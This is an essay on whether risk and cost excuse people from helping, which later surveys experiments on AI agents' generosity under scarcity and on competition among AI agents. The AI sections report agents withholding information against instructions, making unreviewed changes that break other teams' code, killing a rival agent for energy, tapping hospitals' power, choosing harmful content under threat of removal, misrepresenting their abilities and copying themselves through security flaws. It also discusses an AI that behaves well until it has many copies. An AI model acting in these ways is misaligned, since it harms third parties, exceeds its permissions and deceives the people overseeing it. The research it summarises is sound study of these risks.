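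Anyone who gives only on these terms is making an exchange, like the Taiwanese donors who hoped for protection from misfortune. Most believers probably have mixed motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on supererogation, Thomas Aquinas thought going beyond duty had merit both as a surer way to everlasting life and as a good in itself, because it aimed at something higher than keeping the commandments. The Church later taught that the saints had earned more merit than they needed and that the Church could pass the surplus on to ordinary sinners, who eventually paid money for it.

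Luther and Calvin rejected the whole scheme. They held that nobody can do even what God strictly requires, and Luther taught that people are saved by grace, not by what they do. A helper who believes this can't expect to earn anything by helping. If people kept giving mainly for a heavenly reward, strict Protestants should give up much sooner than Catholics, but the two groups differ in so many other ways that a simple comparison would prove little.

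Individual lives are more informative about what sustains giving when a person's faith fails but they continue the work. Mother Teresa's letters, published ten years after her death, describe decades in which she did not feel God's presence, and in one she wrote that heaven meant nothing to her. She continued to run her homes for the dying in Calcutta. This suggests that the prospect of reward was not her only reason for continuing, although she also had vows to keep and an order that fed her.

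Religion probably sustains giving more through the communities it creates, which can help a member in a bad month, than through the promise of heaven. A reward after death doesn't pay for food now. Without that help, a believer who gives away her last $700 is as vulnerable to a cut in her work hours as an unbeliever who does the same.

### Does risk excuse people from helping?

A person with none of these protections may reasonably refuse to help. Whether her refusal is also wrong depends on how much morality can demand. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Peter Singer argued that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Someone who passes a child drowning in a pond must pull the child out, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer saw no relevant difference between this child and one starving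 thousands of miles away.

Singer's principle allows for personal risk, because losing one's home may be comparable to what the other person stands to lose. But the helper's own loss counts for no more than anyone else's, which amounts to making w = 1 a duty. The cook would lose 0.451 units by guaranteeing the rent and the tenant would gain 1, so the cook would have to do it despite the danger.

Many philosophers think it is too demanding to require people to give until they are nearly as badly off as those they help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes several replies. One is that the demands are high but correct, and that comfortable people have an interest in thinking otherwise. Another is that no one has justified a special permission to favour oneself. But the pond case can't establish the full requirement, because the rescuer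 only gets wet clothes. That would take a case in which almost everyone agrees that a person must lose both legs to save a child.

Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests extra weight, perhaps up to ten times as much as a stranger's. With a weight of ten, the cook's loss counts as 4.51 units against the tenant's gain of 1, so she may refuse. The rich helper's loss of 0.003 counts as only 0.03, so she must help. The same rule applies to both, but the cook may refuse because she would lose far more by helping.

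Most of that excuse comes from the cook's poverty rather than the risk. Even if the guarantee were insured, she would lose 0.329 units, and she could still refuse if she may count her own losses ten times. Insurance changes whether she must help only if she may count her losses between about 2.2 and 3 times. In that range, she must help if she is insured but may refuse if she isn't. If a default would leave her with $1, the range widens to between about 1.5 and 3.

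People may also be entitled to give extra weight to the worst losses. On some views, someone may avoid a headache only if the benefit to others is less than five times as great as her loss, but may keep her legs or her life even if the benefit is twenty or thirty times as great. Risk would then excuse more than these calculations allow. But such views must not let every small chance of a terrible loss excuse someone from helping. Driving an injured stranger to hospital carries a tiny risk of a fatal crash, and hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to leave him by the road.

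### One pond after another

The risk argument depends on repetition, and so does much of the case against Singer. Rescuing one child from a pond ruins one set of clothes, but someone who passed a drowning child every few minutes, and rescued each one, would have no time for anything else. Suppose a woman with $20,000 in savings and no spare income can give $1,000 at a time, and each gift brings a different stranger 1 unit of utility. If her utility is logarithmic, her first gift lowers her own utility by 0.05 units, her tenth by 0.10 and her nineteenth by 0.69.

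| How she may count her own loss | Gifts she must make | Savings left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same as anyone else's | 19 | $1,000 |
| Ten times | 10 | $10,000 |
| Ten times for the first gift, eleven for the second, and so on | 5 | $15,000 |

Even with Scheffler's generous allowance, she would have to give half her savings. The last row follows a suggestion that people may weigh their own interests more heavily as their past sacrifices add up. A lifetime cap on what morality can demand would be simpler, but a person who had reached it would not have to spend even $1 to save a drowning child. Under the rising scale she would, because losing $1 would barely affect her. The table also leaves out risk. If a large bill might arrive at any time, each gift is a bigger sacrifice than the table shows, and she may stop sooner.

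Liam Murphy would limit the duty differently, by asking each person to do only the share she would have if everyone did theirs. This protects a willing giver from having to make up for everyone who refuses. But suppose two people could save a stranger for $10 each, and one of them walks away. On Murphy's view the other has no duty to pay the full $20, which seems too lenient when the cost is so small.

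Some people accept risk as part of their work. Firefighters who enter a burning house often say they were only doing their job. In 1847 the American Medical Association's first code of ethics required doctors to keep working through epidemics even at the risk of their lives, so Urmson's doctor might simply have been doing his duty. There was no consensus on this duty before then, according to *Heroism is Not a Plan*, a Bioethics Today article by someone who worked in Liberia during the Ebola epidemic. The article argues that reminding staff of their duties won't keep hospitals open when staff fear for themselves and their families, and that relying on their altruism is poor planning.

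An excuse based on risk is also weaker if the person could easily have removed the risk. If the cook could insure the guarantee for $75 and chooses not to, she can still use the expense as an excuse, but no longer the danger. Some people also claim the excuse without being entitled to it, like the students in Exley's experiment who became wary of risk to a charity mainly when caution left more money for themselves.

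### More admirable and less required

John Rawls wrote that supererogatory acts would normally be duties "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself". It may seem odd that the same loss both releases people from a duty and earns them admiration for ignoring the release. The formulas used so far suggest why. If people may count their own losses M times, helping is required only when

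L / B < 1 / M

A person who doesn't need to be forced will help when

L / B < w

Once the ratio of the helper's loss to the recipient's gain passes a certain point, nobody can demand help, and only people who give others' welfare a high weight (w) will still provide it. If M is 10, that point is 0.1. When the cook guarantees the rent at a ratio of 0.451, she shows that she gives the tenant's welfare at least 45 per cent of the weight she gives her own. The rich helper who gives the same guarantee shows only a weight above 0.3 per cent. Observers admire the cook more because her act is much better evidence that she cares.

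This holds only if she expects no return and understands the risk. It also doesn't make wasteful sacrifice admirable. Some philosophers would say that a bystander shouldn't run into a burning house when he has almost no chance of saving anyone, because he accepts a huge loss for a tiny expected gain.

Dorsey (2013) treats Rawls's remark as a summary of the traditional view, but rejects that view. *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* also disputes the idea that sacrifice prevents supererogatory acts from being duties. Forgiving someone may require no sacrifice and still be optional, so sacrifice can't be the only thing that limits duty.

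The people Colby and Damon interviewed said they had sacrificed nothing. If they were right, and cost is what releases people from a duty to give, then perhaps they were only doing their duty. Many people who go far beyond duty do say that they had no choice, although they would probably not expect the same of everyone else. The problem mostly disappears if cost means what a person stands to lose, not how she feels about losing it. By that definition, the doctor who gladly went to the plague city still faced a cost, because he could catch the plague.

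## Do AI agents stop helping when help costs them?

AI agents, like people, can lose something by helping. Researchers have begun to test whether these agents help less when helping uses up what they need, as the risk argument predicts.

### What can an AI agent lose?

Suppose an accountant gives an agent $50 of computing a day to prepare invoices, and another firm's agent asks it to repair a damaged file, which would use $5. If the agent helps, the accountant pays the $5, and the agent might run out of budget before it finishes the invoices. If it runs out often, the accountant may shut it down. An owner may also set the budget in tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies charge) or in turns (single responses, each of which can include several actions).

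When an AI agent runs up costs, its owner's loss is often the only certain one. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) relays stories of researchers using up their budgets and of one student accidentally exhausting a whole course's tokens. The money lost belonged to the people paying for the agents rather than to the agents themselves.

Giving away an owner's resources is therefore different from bearing a loss oneself. A cashier who gives a hungry customer a sandwich from the shelf may be kind, but the shop bears the cost unless she pays for it or loses her job. The accountant is the altruist if the accountant told the agent to help other firms; otherwise, the agent has given up something of the accountant's without consent.

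Whether an AI agent can bear a loss as a person does depends on the unsettled question of whether it has interests of its own. Experimenters avoid this question by counting anything that lowers the agent's score or ends its participation as a loss. By that standard, an agent can absorb losses up to its spare budget plus whatever its owner would add. An owner could double that budget in a few seconds, much faster than most people could double their savings.

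### Gifts of tokens, and help that costs nothing

*Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2023) reports a dictator game played by four OpenAI language models in December 2022. The researchers promised to buy between 10 and 1,000 tokens of a model's services and let it share them with another model, the experimenter or a charity. In an initial test with nobody else involved, only the most capable model, text-davinci-003, usually took as many tokens as it could, doing so in 92 per cent of trials.

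That model also shared the most, a median of 30 per cent. It gave about a third to other models but only 22 per cent to the experimenter and 24 per cent to charity. The other three models typically shared 1 per cent or less, and the weakest often replied with garbled text.

Johnson and Obradovich are suitably cautious in calling this behaviour consistent with altruism. They actually bought the tokens, but the money went to OpenAI, and it isn't obvious that a model gains anything from answering more questions. The experiment is better evidence of how a model responds to a description of a sacrifice than of how it acts when it has something to lose.

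More recent agents sometimes withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Agents lost nothing by sending information and kept their own copy, and the instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. To find out why groups fell short, the researchers also ran versions in which software made the requests for information or answered them. The table shows the tasks completed as a share of what perfect cooperation would achieve.

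| Model | Agents request and answer | Requests automatic | Answers automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini did well once software answered the requests, so they understood the job. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these agents were withholding information, and the agents' written reasoning often contained explicit decisions to do so. Withholding may not fully explain o3-mini's results, because it sent nearly as many truthful answers as it received requests when the agents made the requests themselves. The large number of automatic requests may have been part of the problem.

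A small bonus for each truthful answer made the withholding models more helpful. So an agent that doesn't help isn't necessarily avoiding a sacrifice, and an experiment on whether sacrifice reduces helping has to begin with agents that help when they give up little by doing so.

### Fewer turns, fewer favours

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) begins with two AI agents, here called Alice and Bob, who work as programmers on the same files. Each has its own task and earns 10 points for every test its work passes. Alice's task requires a change to a file that only Bob can edit, and she is supposed to ask a reviewer to make it. The reviewer handles requests during the first two of twelve tasks and then stops responding. Bob's tasks never depend on Alice, so he can expect no favour in return, and nobody tells him to help.

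In the study, a favour is a change that Bob makes without review, that goes beyond his own task and that Alice's task needs. An offer or a failed attempt doesn't count. A favour is harmful if it makes things worse for anyone other than Alice. For example, Alice may need to load 1,000 records at a time when the shared limit is 100. Bob could safely add a separate limit for her, but raising the shared limit may break another team's program. In half of the tasks after the reviewer disappears, the obvious change breaks something belonging to a team that isn't present. A favour counted as harmful if that team's tests failed, then passed once the favour was undone.

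They tested each of four models on two 500-task versions that differed only in the opening tasks. The ranges below cover both.

| Model | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours, where the obvious change did damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67–70% | 25–50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42–60% | 52–70% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34–43% | 43–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 0–1% |

Agents therefore often help without being told to, and somebody else often bears the burden. But the ranking of models depends on the setting. When Choudhury and colleagues repeated the test with files from real software projects, Claude did favours in 89 per cent of tasks, the most of any model, and GPT in 56 per cent. In that version, Bob could do a favour simply by approving a change Alice had already written.

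The researchers varied how many turns Bob had for each task to see what happens when helping competes with the helper's own work. They did this only with GPT-6 Luna, in 20 runs per condition, or 200 tasks after the reviewer stopped responding.

| Bob's turns per task | Told to help? | Tasks with a favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | No | 86% |
| 8 | No | 43% |
| 4 | No | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | 87% |

The first three rows fit the risk argument. With four turns and no instruction to help, Bob still completed 98 per cent of his own tasks, so he seems to have saved his turns for himself. The last row shows that he didn't need to save them. One turn can include many actions, so four were enough for him to do his own tasks and help.

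The instruction told Bob to finish his own work and then "always attempt" the change, which is stronger than Choudhury and colleagues' description of it as asking him to help when possible. It also told him to look for requests addressed to the reviewer, and said he could do both jobs in a single response. Some of the increase may therefore have come from showing Bob how to fit the favour in.

The scarcity here is also mild. Bob gets a fresh set of turns for every task, so helping in one doesn't leave him with fewer turns for the next, whereas the cook's reserves shrink each time a tenant defaults. The experiment tests whether agents economise within a task, but not whether they would help less if the losses from helping accumulated.

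### A penalty for favours that go wrong

Another part of the same study is closer to personal risk, though the researchers designed it to reduce harm. They told both agents that each would lose 10 points for every test that failed for an absent team. Bob earned nothing for helping, so if he cared only about his score, he should have stopped.

Bob mostly kept helping. In tasks where the obvious change did damage, the share in which he did a favour fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of favours that were harmful fell from 44 to 24 per cent as he chose safer ways to help. Assuming each harmful favour broke one test, he still lost about 2.4 points per favour on average.

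So this agent kept helping even though doing so lowered its expected score, much as the Hamburg students gave more once they had a safe way to give. The penalty may not be why its favours became safer, because reports of the damage came with the penalty. In separate runs with reports but no penalty, the harmful share fell to 21–26 per cent and favours became slightly more common.

### Help when shutdown is near

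Bob risked only a low score, but the agents in *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) could run out of the energy that kept them running. Six agents shared a simulated world for up to 25 days, each starting with 38 units of energy. An agent used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every call to its language model, and the simulation removed it when its energy reached zero. The only way to create more energy was to solve one of three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 or 34 units. Agents could also talk, vote for a leader and give each other energy.

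In the 12 main worlds, which used GPT and DeepSeek models, most agents were in trouble from the start. The average agent spent about 4.9 units a day, earned about 1.2, and lasted 11 days. Even so, agents made 86 transfers, including 34 to agents that couldn't pay the next day's charge. Of those recipients, 30 survived the day.

This suggests that scarcity doesn't simply stop help, but the gifts were small. They averaged 1.6 units of energy, about a third of what an agent used in a day, and made up less than 4 per cent of all the energy the agents ever had. Givers could also benefit, because 18 of the transfers were loans that the borrower at least partly repaid, and an agent kept alive could vote for its rescuer as leader. In two of the 12 worlds, no agent gave anything.

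Zhang and Shang then changed one feature at a time, testing each change in four worlds. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents rescued one another. When energy was still tracked but running out had no consequences, transfers fell from 41 to 1 and rescues from 12 to none. Giving energy away could no longer harm the giver, but nobody needed rescuing either. The result therefore shows that agents responded to need, but not whether potential harm to themselves had made them give less.

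In another world without puzzles, the agents had no way to earn and gave nothing. People with savings but no income might do the same. But a separate limit on model calls ended all six agents while they still had energy, so a gift of energy wouldn't have saved any of them.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to collect. Every step used at least one unit. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other agent and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and never shared, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83 per cent and never attacked, and GPT-4.1 did neither. The published figures imply only six trials per model, so 83 per cent would be five trials.

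GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six when the researchers called the situation a game. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so it is only suggestive. Claude's sharing is also odd, because each unit it gave away shortened its own life by a step and lengthened the other agent's by at most one, and both started with the same amount. An agent that valued both lives equally would have had no reason to share. Claude seems to have been following a habit of generosity without weighing its loss against the other agent's gain.

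### Scarcity, threats and harm to others

If scarcity were what stopped agents from sharing, they would share when they had plenty. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested 11 models at three levels of resources. Four copies of a model each used one unit of power per turn and had to survive 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery, give each other power if they met at a table, or take 10 units from a grid that, according to their instructions, supplied human hospitals and homes.

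In the two more comfortable settings, every agent started with enough power to survive. Agents almost never transferred power in any setting, so scarcity can't be the reason, although no agent in the comfortable settings needed a gift. In the poorest setting, 2.5 units each from the battery would have kept every agent alive, but the models that avoided the grid survived less than half the time.

Scarcity had more effect on harm. Five of the 11 models changed how often they used the grid as resources shrank, while the other six didn't change significantly. Copies of Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid about 20 times per run when power was plentiful and 31 times when it was scarce, out of a possible 52. When the researchers added messages describing guilt after an agent used the grid and satisfaction after it was friendly, Qwen's use in the poorest setting fell from 31 times per run to 7.

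*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents act when threatened with removal. The agents chose internet memes to post and earned points, called karma, when the memes were popular. Some memes were harmful, such as those that contained slurs or mocked a disability. In the high-pressure version, agents had to reach 50,000 karma or be removed from the simulation, and their instructions also included a history of losses and some blame. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this version, by an average of 15 percentage points.

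To find out which part of the pressure mattered, the researchers varied the parts separately for three models facing the same 33 events.

| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Demand as much karma as possible | −2.0 |
| Add threatening language | −3.0 |
| Raise the target, without removal | −1.0 |
| Add removal for missing the target, in calm language | +9.2 |
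| Make the wording aggressive as well | +2.0 |

Only the removal rule had a clear effect, and even that could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 points. Harmful memes were a bad way to survive, which counts against reading the effect as evidence that agents become less considerate when their own survival is at stake. The site removed some of these memes, so the best one available for an event earned an average of about 2,900 karma, compared with about 5,400 for the best harmless one. Avoiding harmful memes was therefore not a sacrifice, although the agents seem to have treated it as one.

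The researchers also reran the high-pressure version with each model advising a client instead of playing for itself. Harmful choices rose from 40 to 49 per cent, when they should have fallen if self-preservation explained them. Most of the rise came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash. In the other two, the increase was one extra meme out of 33. The agents may have picked up the idea that provocative content works and used it more when a target seemed urgent, regardless of who would suffer if it was missed.

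### Same sacrifice, different models

Models also differ when the sacrifice is identical. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 agents in nine city blocks with room for 50 each. A resident's satisfaction depended on d, the share of the block that was full:

satisfaction = 2d if d ≤ 0.5, and 1.5 − d if d > 0.5

Suppose an agent moves from a block with 30 residents to one with 20. Its satisfaction falls from 0.90 to 0.84. The 29 residents it leaves behind gain 0.02 each, and the 20 it joins gain 0.04 each, for a total of 1.38. The move is worthwhile for an agent if w, the weight it gives to others' welfare, is above 0.06/1.38, or 1/23.

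Some models hardly ever met even this low threshold. Moves that helped the group without benefiting the mover made up 0.3 per cent of all moves for o1-mini and none for o3-mini, compared with 52 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 54 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini percentages are all multiples of one-thirteenth, so they may rest on as few as 13 moves. Every agent was instructed to consider both its own satisfaction and the group's, so the agents weren't acting entirely unprompted.

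A public message board changed some models' behaviour more than others', although it did not change what an agent gave up by making a move. With the board, the share of such moves rose from zero to 23 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B but only to 2.7 per cent for o1-mini, and fell from 31 to 6 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1.

Researchers can also change a model's generosity by altering its internal activity. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, recorded the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B while it gave altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas. They then added multiples of the average difference between the two to the model's activity while it played a dictator game with $100. The average gift rose from $15 to $55. For a giver with logarithmic utility, this would mean raising w from about 0.18 to 1.2, so that the recipient counted for more than the giver.

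Steering the model to be less altruistic worked less reliably. Mild steering reduced gifts slightly, but stronger steering increased them again, and extreme settings made the answers incoherent. The model's words also changed more than its actions. When it had to compensate another player for a loss it had caused, ratings of how altruistic it sounded tripled, but the amount it offered rose by only half. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same subject with pairs of prompts that differ only in the word "generous" or "selfish".

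### Limited resources, or different priorities?

Agents may help less under pressure because they are conserving what they need, as in the risk argument, or because their instructions and training prioritise something else. The fall from 86 per cent to zero as Bob's turns ran short fits both explanations. He had fewer turns to spare, but he was also instructed to maximise his own points and shown a countdown of his remaining turns.

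Choudhury and colleagues separated the two by changing the instructions while keeping the number of turns fixed. With four turns, telling Bob to help raised the share of tasks with a favour from zero to 87 per cent. With 15 turns, telling him to make only the changes his own task needed lowered it from 86 per cent to zero. The amount of help therefore depended heavily on the instructions, whether turns were scarce or plentiful. It also depended on how the system displayed failed tests. With the same tasks and 15 turns, showing a different line of the error report raised the share from 65 to 86 per cent, a change about half the size of that from cutting the turns to eight.

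For the models tested so far, priorities explain behavior better than scarcity does. Some agents withheld free information, and models behaved differently even when moving house would cost them the same. The steering experiment, which kept the stakes constant, also supports this conclusion.

Agents responded more to whether running out of energy or missing a target had consequences than to alarming words. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference in the energy worlds, and threats without a removal rule made little difference to the choice of memes. What an agent stands to lose seems to affect how much it helps when its instructions leave the matter open, but a clear instruction can override that effect.

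Bob's problem is less like the cook's, because telling her to guarantee another tenant's rent wouldn't put money in her account, whereas Bob already had the turns he needed. A better test would give him 60 turns for all twelve tasks and let unused turns carry over. If his own work took four turns per task, he would have 12 to spare, and each favour would permanently reduce that reserve. The researchers could give two groups of agents the same instructions about helping but, without telling the agents, restore the turns that one group used on favours. If only the other group stopped helping as its reserve ran down, the risk argument would apply to agents much as it does to people.

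## Would competition remove benevolent AI agents?

An AI agent that kept helping even as its budget ran low could still die out if people made more copies of its rivals, whether or not anyone objected to its generosity. Suppose a firm rents out two versions of the accountant's invoicing agent, identical except that the generous version also repairs damaged files for strangers and pays for the computing out of its earnings. The firm spends each version's profit on more copies of that version, so the number of ordinary agents grows by 10 per cent a month and the number of generous ones by 8 per cent. If the firm starts with equal numbers, a third of its agents will be generous after about three years, and one in a hundred after 21 years.

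This example does not depend on personal risk. The repairs could cost the same every month, and no agent has to go bankrupt. Adding risk makes matters worse, because some generous agents may also run out of money.

### Three conditions for selection

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires that individuals vary, that new individuals resemble earlier ones (heredity), and that some variants leave more copies than others (differential propagation). Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Companies, armies and private users want different things from their agents, so agents will vary. Developers build new agents by adjusting old ones, and even those who train a model from scratch reuse data and designs that worked before. Customers will adopt some agents more than others.

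Hendrycks expects the AI agents that win out to be selfish, meaning that they spread their own traits at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, an agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also commit crimes that would go undetected, so it does better whenever such a crime would benefit it. An agent that is free to refuse a stranger has the same kind of advantage over one that must help.

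Hendrycks doesn't expect reciprocity to protect people, because humans will have little to offer an AI that is far more capable than they are. But copies of the same agent are like clones, so by Hamilton's rule selection would favour help between them whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Benevolence could therefore survive among copies without extending to anyone else.

Hendrycks bases the argument on the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into two parts. Let g be 1 for a generous agent and 0 for an ordinary one, n the number of copies an agent leaves (counting itself), n̄ the average of n, and d the difference in g between an agent and its copies. Then

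change in average g = Cov(n, g)/n̄ + E(n × d)/n̄

The first part is selection, which lowers the generous share from 50 to 49.54 per cent in the firm's first month. The second part covers anything that changes between an agent and its copies, including deliberate redesign. If the firm made one in every hundred ordinary agents in the new generation generous, that would add 0.50 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.46 points removed by selection.

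So designers can keep benevolence from dwindling by repeatedly restoring it. Hendrycks answers that other developers won't bother, and their less altruistic agents will win the customers.

### Twenty agents and two markets

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each population had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. For 25 rounds, the agents answered arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, and in the other they paid 1 unit for every token they wrote.

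When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new one. To create the new agent, they picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". As a control, they ran populations without money, in which they removed two random agents each round and copied random survivors. They ran each version ten times.

| | Round 1 | Fines for errors, round 25 | Charge for tokens, round 25 | No selection, round 25 |
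| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 37–38% | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer | about 310 | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Surviving family lines, out of 20 | 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The control isolates the second part of the Price equation. Accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, which could be chance or could mean that Claude's rewrites tend to make prompts more thorough. Up to half of the 57-point gain in the market with fines may therefore not be due to competition. In the market that charged for tokens, selection acted against accuracy and easily outweighed any gain from rewriting. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, and the survivors' prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory".

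Accuracy had no price in that market, and it collapsed because agents that wrote out fewer steps made more mistakes. The agents couldn't have planned this, since they had no memory and never learned the payment rules.

These agents did not interact, so the experiment can't show how competition affects generosity. But it suggests that if helpful agents write more, because they check what others need or explain what they have done, a market that charges for tokens could remove them even if customers liked being helped. A market that fined mistakes might preserve helpfulness if helpful agents were also more accurate.

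An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) addresses the question more directly. Its agents played a donor game, in which the recipient gains more than the donor gives up. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Pilgrim and colleagues report that cooperation rose over ten generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those based on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no control, so some of these changes could reflect how each model rewrites strategies.

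### A world where selfish agents did worst

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a band of hunter-gatherers and found that selfishness mostly failed. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who shared their concern for others, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. All agents could gather plants safely, hunt together for more food, share, rob, fight and have children, who inherited their parent's type.

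The table counts the runs in which at least one agent of each type was alive after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate and share | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

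Selfish agents had the worst record, partly because they saw each other as threats and sometimes attacked first. Universal agents survived every run in which agents couldn't see one another's types. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one and refused to help. Universal agents didn't need to judge anyone, and other agents couldn't mistake their intentions for long.

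Zhou and colleagues conclude that unconditional helpers do best when judging others is hard. Their results support this only when agents' types are hidden. When agents instead had less time to communicate, reciprocal agents survived more often. Each setting was also run only four times, and a type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive all four one time in 16.

The researchers also built part of the selfish agents' failure into the rules. They defined selfish parents as giving their children no care, although newborns usually needed food from a parent to survive. An AI agent doesn't have to raise its copies, so this handicap wouldn't apply to it.

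### When does help pay for itself?

The hunter-gatherers needed partners, so a reputation for helping could bring an agent food. The arithmetic agents had nothing to gain from one another. Suppose each act of help costs the giver c and is worth b to the recipient. Let p be the chance that a generous agent gets help when it needs it, and q the chance that a selfish one does. Generous agents then come out ahead if

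b × (p − q) > c

If repairing a file costs the helper $5 and is worth $20 to the recipient, generosity loses when everyone receives help equally often, because generous agents spend $5 and get no extra help in return. If generous agents get help 60 per cent of the time and selfish ones 20 per cent, generosity wins because the extra help is worth $8 on average (40 per cent of $20), which is more than the $5 cost.

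Universal agents help everyone, so they don't create this difference themselves and depend on others to favour generous partners. When food was plentiful and types were visible, kin-focused agents took the universal agents' help, put their own surplus into their families, and survived more often than the universal agents. The simulation had no mutation, so no new selfish agents could appear once the existing ones died out. It therefore can't show that a community of unconditional helpers would last if a selfish agent later appeared.

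The successful universal agents often received help in return, but they were still altruists because they didn't require it. Selection can preserve this willingness to help without requiring a return where such returns are common. It is much less likely to preserve an agent that never gets help back.

Designers can also write rules that reward agents for helping each other. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. Suppose a planner bids 2, and a solver then bids 5 and earns a reward of 10. The planner ends up 3 ahead and the solver 5 ahead, so the planner profits from helping the solver. The system removed bankrupt agents and copied wealthy ones, and a population of limited agents went from solving 16 per cent of a set of mathematics problems to 57 per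 cent. The payments protect useful help by turning it into exchange, but an agent still earns nothing for helping someone outside the chain of payments.

### Will customers choose helpful agents?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks dogs are a better model for AI than wild animals. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he points out that people bred dogs to be friendly and could select AIs for helpfulness in the same way. Boudry and Friederich (2025) develop this reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. If firms copy the agents that customers like, helpful agents will be copied more, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfishness. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry and Friederich do accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could become a grave danger.

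However, breeders select for what they want. As an article from Human Progress notes, people bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals but not their owners. Customers may likewise want an agent that is kind to them and indifferent to everyone else. The accountant would renew an agent that answered questions patiently, but might cancel one that spent $5 a day on other firms' files. Customer choice protects altruism towards outsiders only if enough customers will pay for it.

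Buyers may also choose badly. Hendrycks points out that an agent can sell well by only appearing useful. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents could rewrite their own instructions while bidding for contracts. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks ecosystem scenarios are further away than they do. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. An agent that does something terrible once in 10,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of passing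 1,000 tests. They add that some AI systems have already exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation.

An economic model by Ely and Szentes (2023), in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines, shows how much can depend on detection. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that if buyers can't perfectly tell ordinary machines from mutants that multiply faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. Among the hunter-gatherers, hiding moral types had the opposite effect, because selfish agents soon revealed themselves by attacking others. A selfish AI that behaved well until it had many copies would fit the economic model better.

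### Can training make generosity permanent?

A hungry person may become less willing to share, but developers could train an agent to give just as readily with $10 left as with $1,000. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a similar proposal for effort, that developers train AIs to work equally hard however much they own. If similar training works for generosity, agents would stay generous even when they had little.

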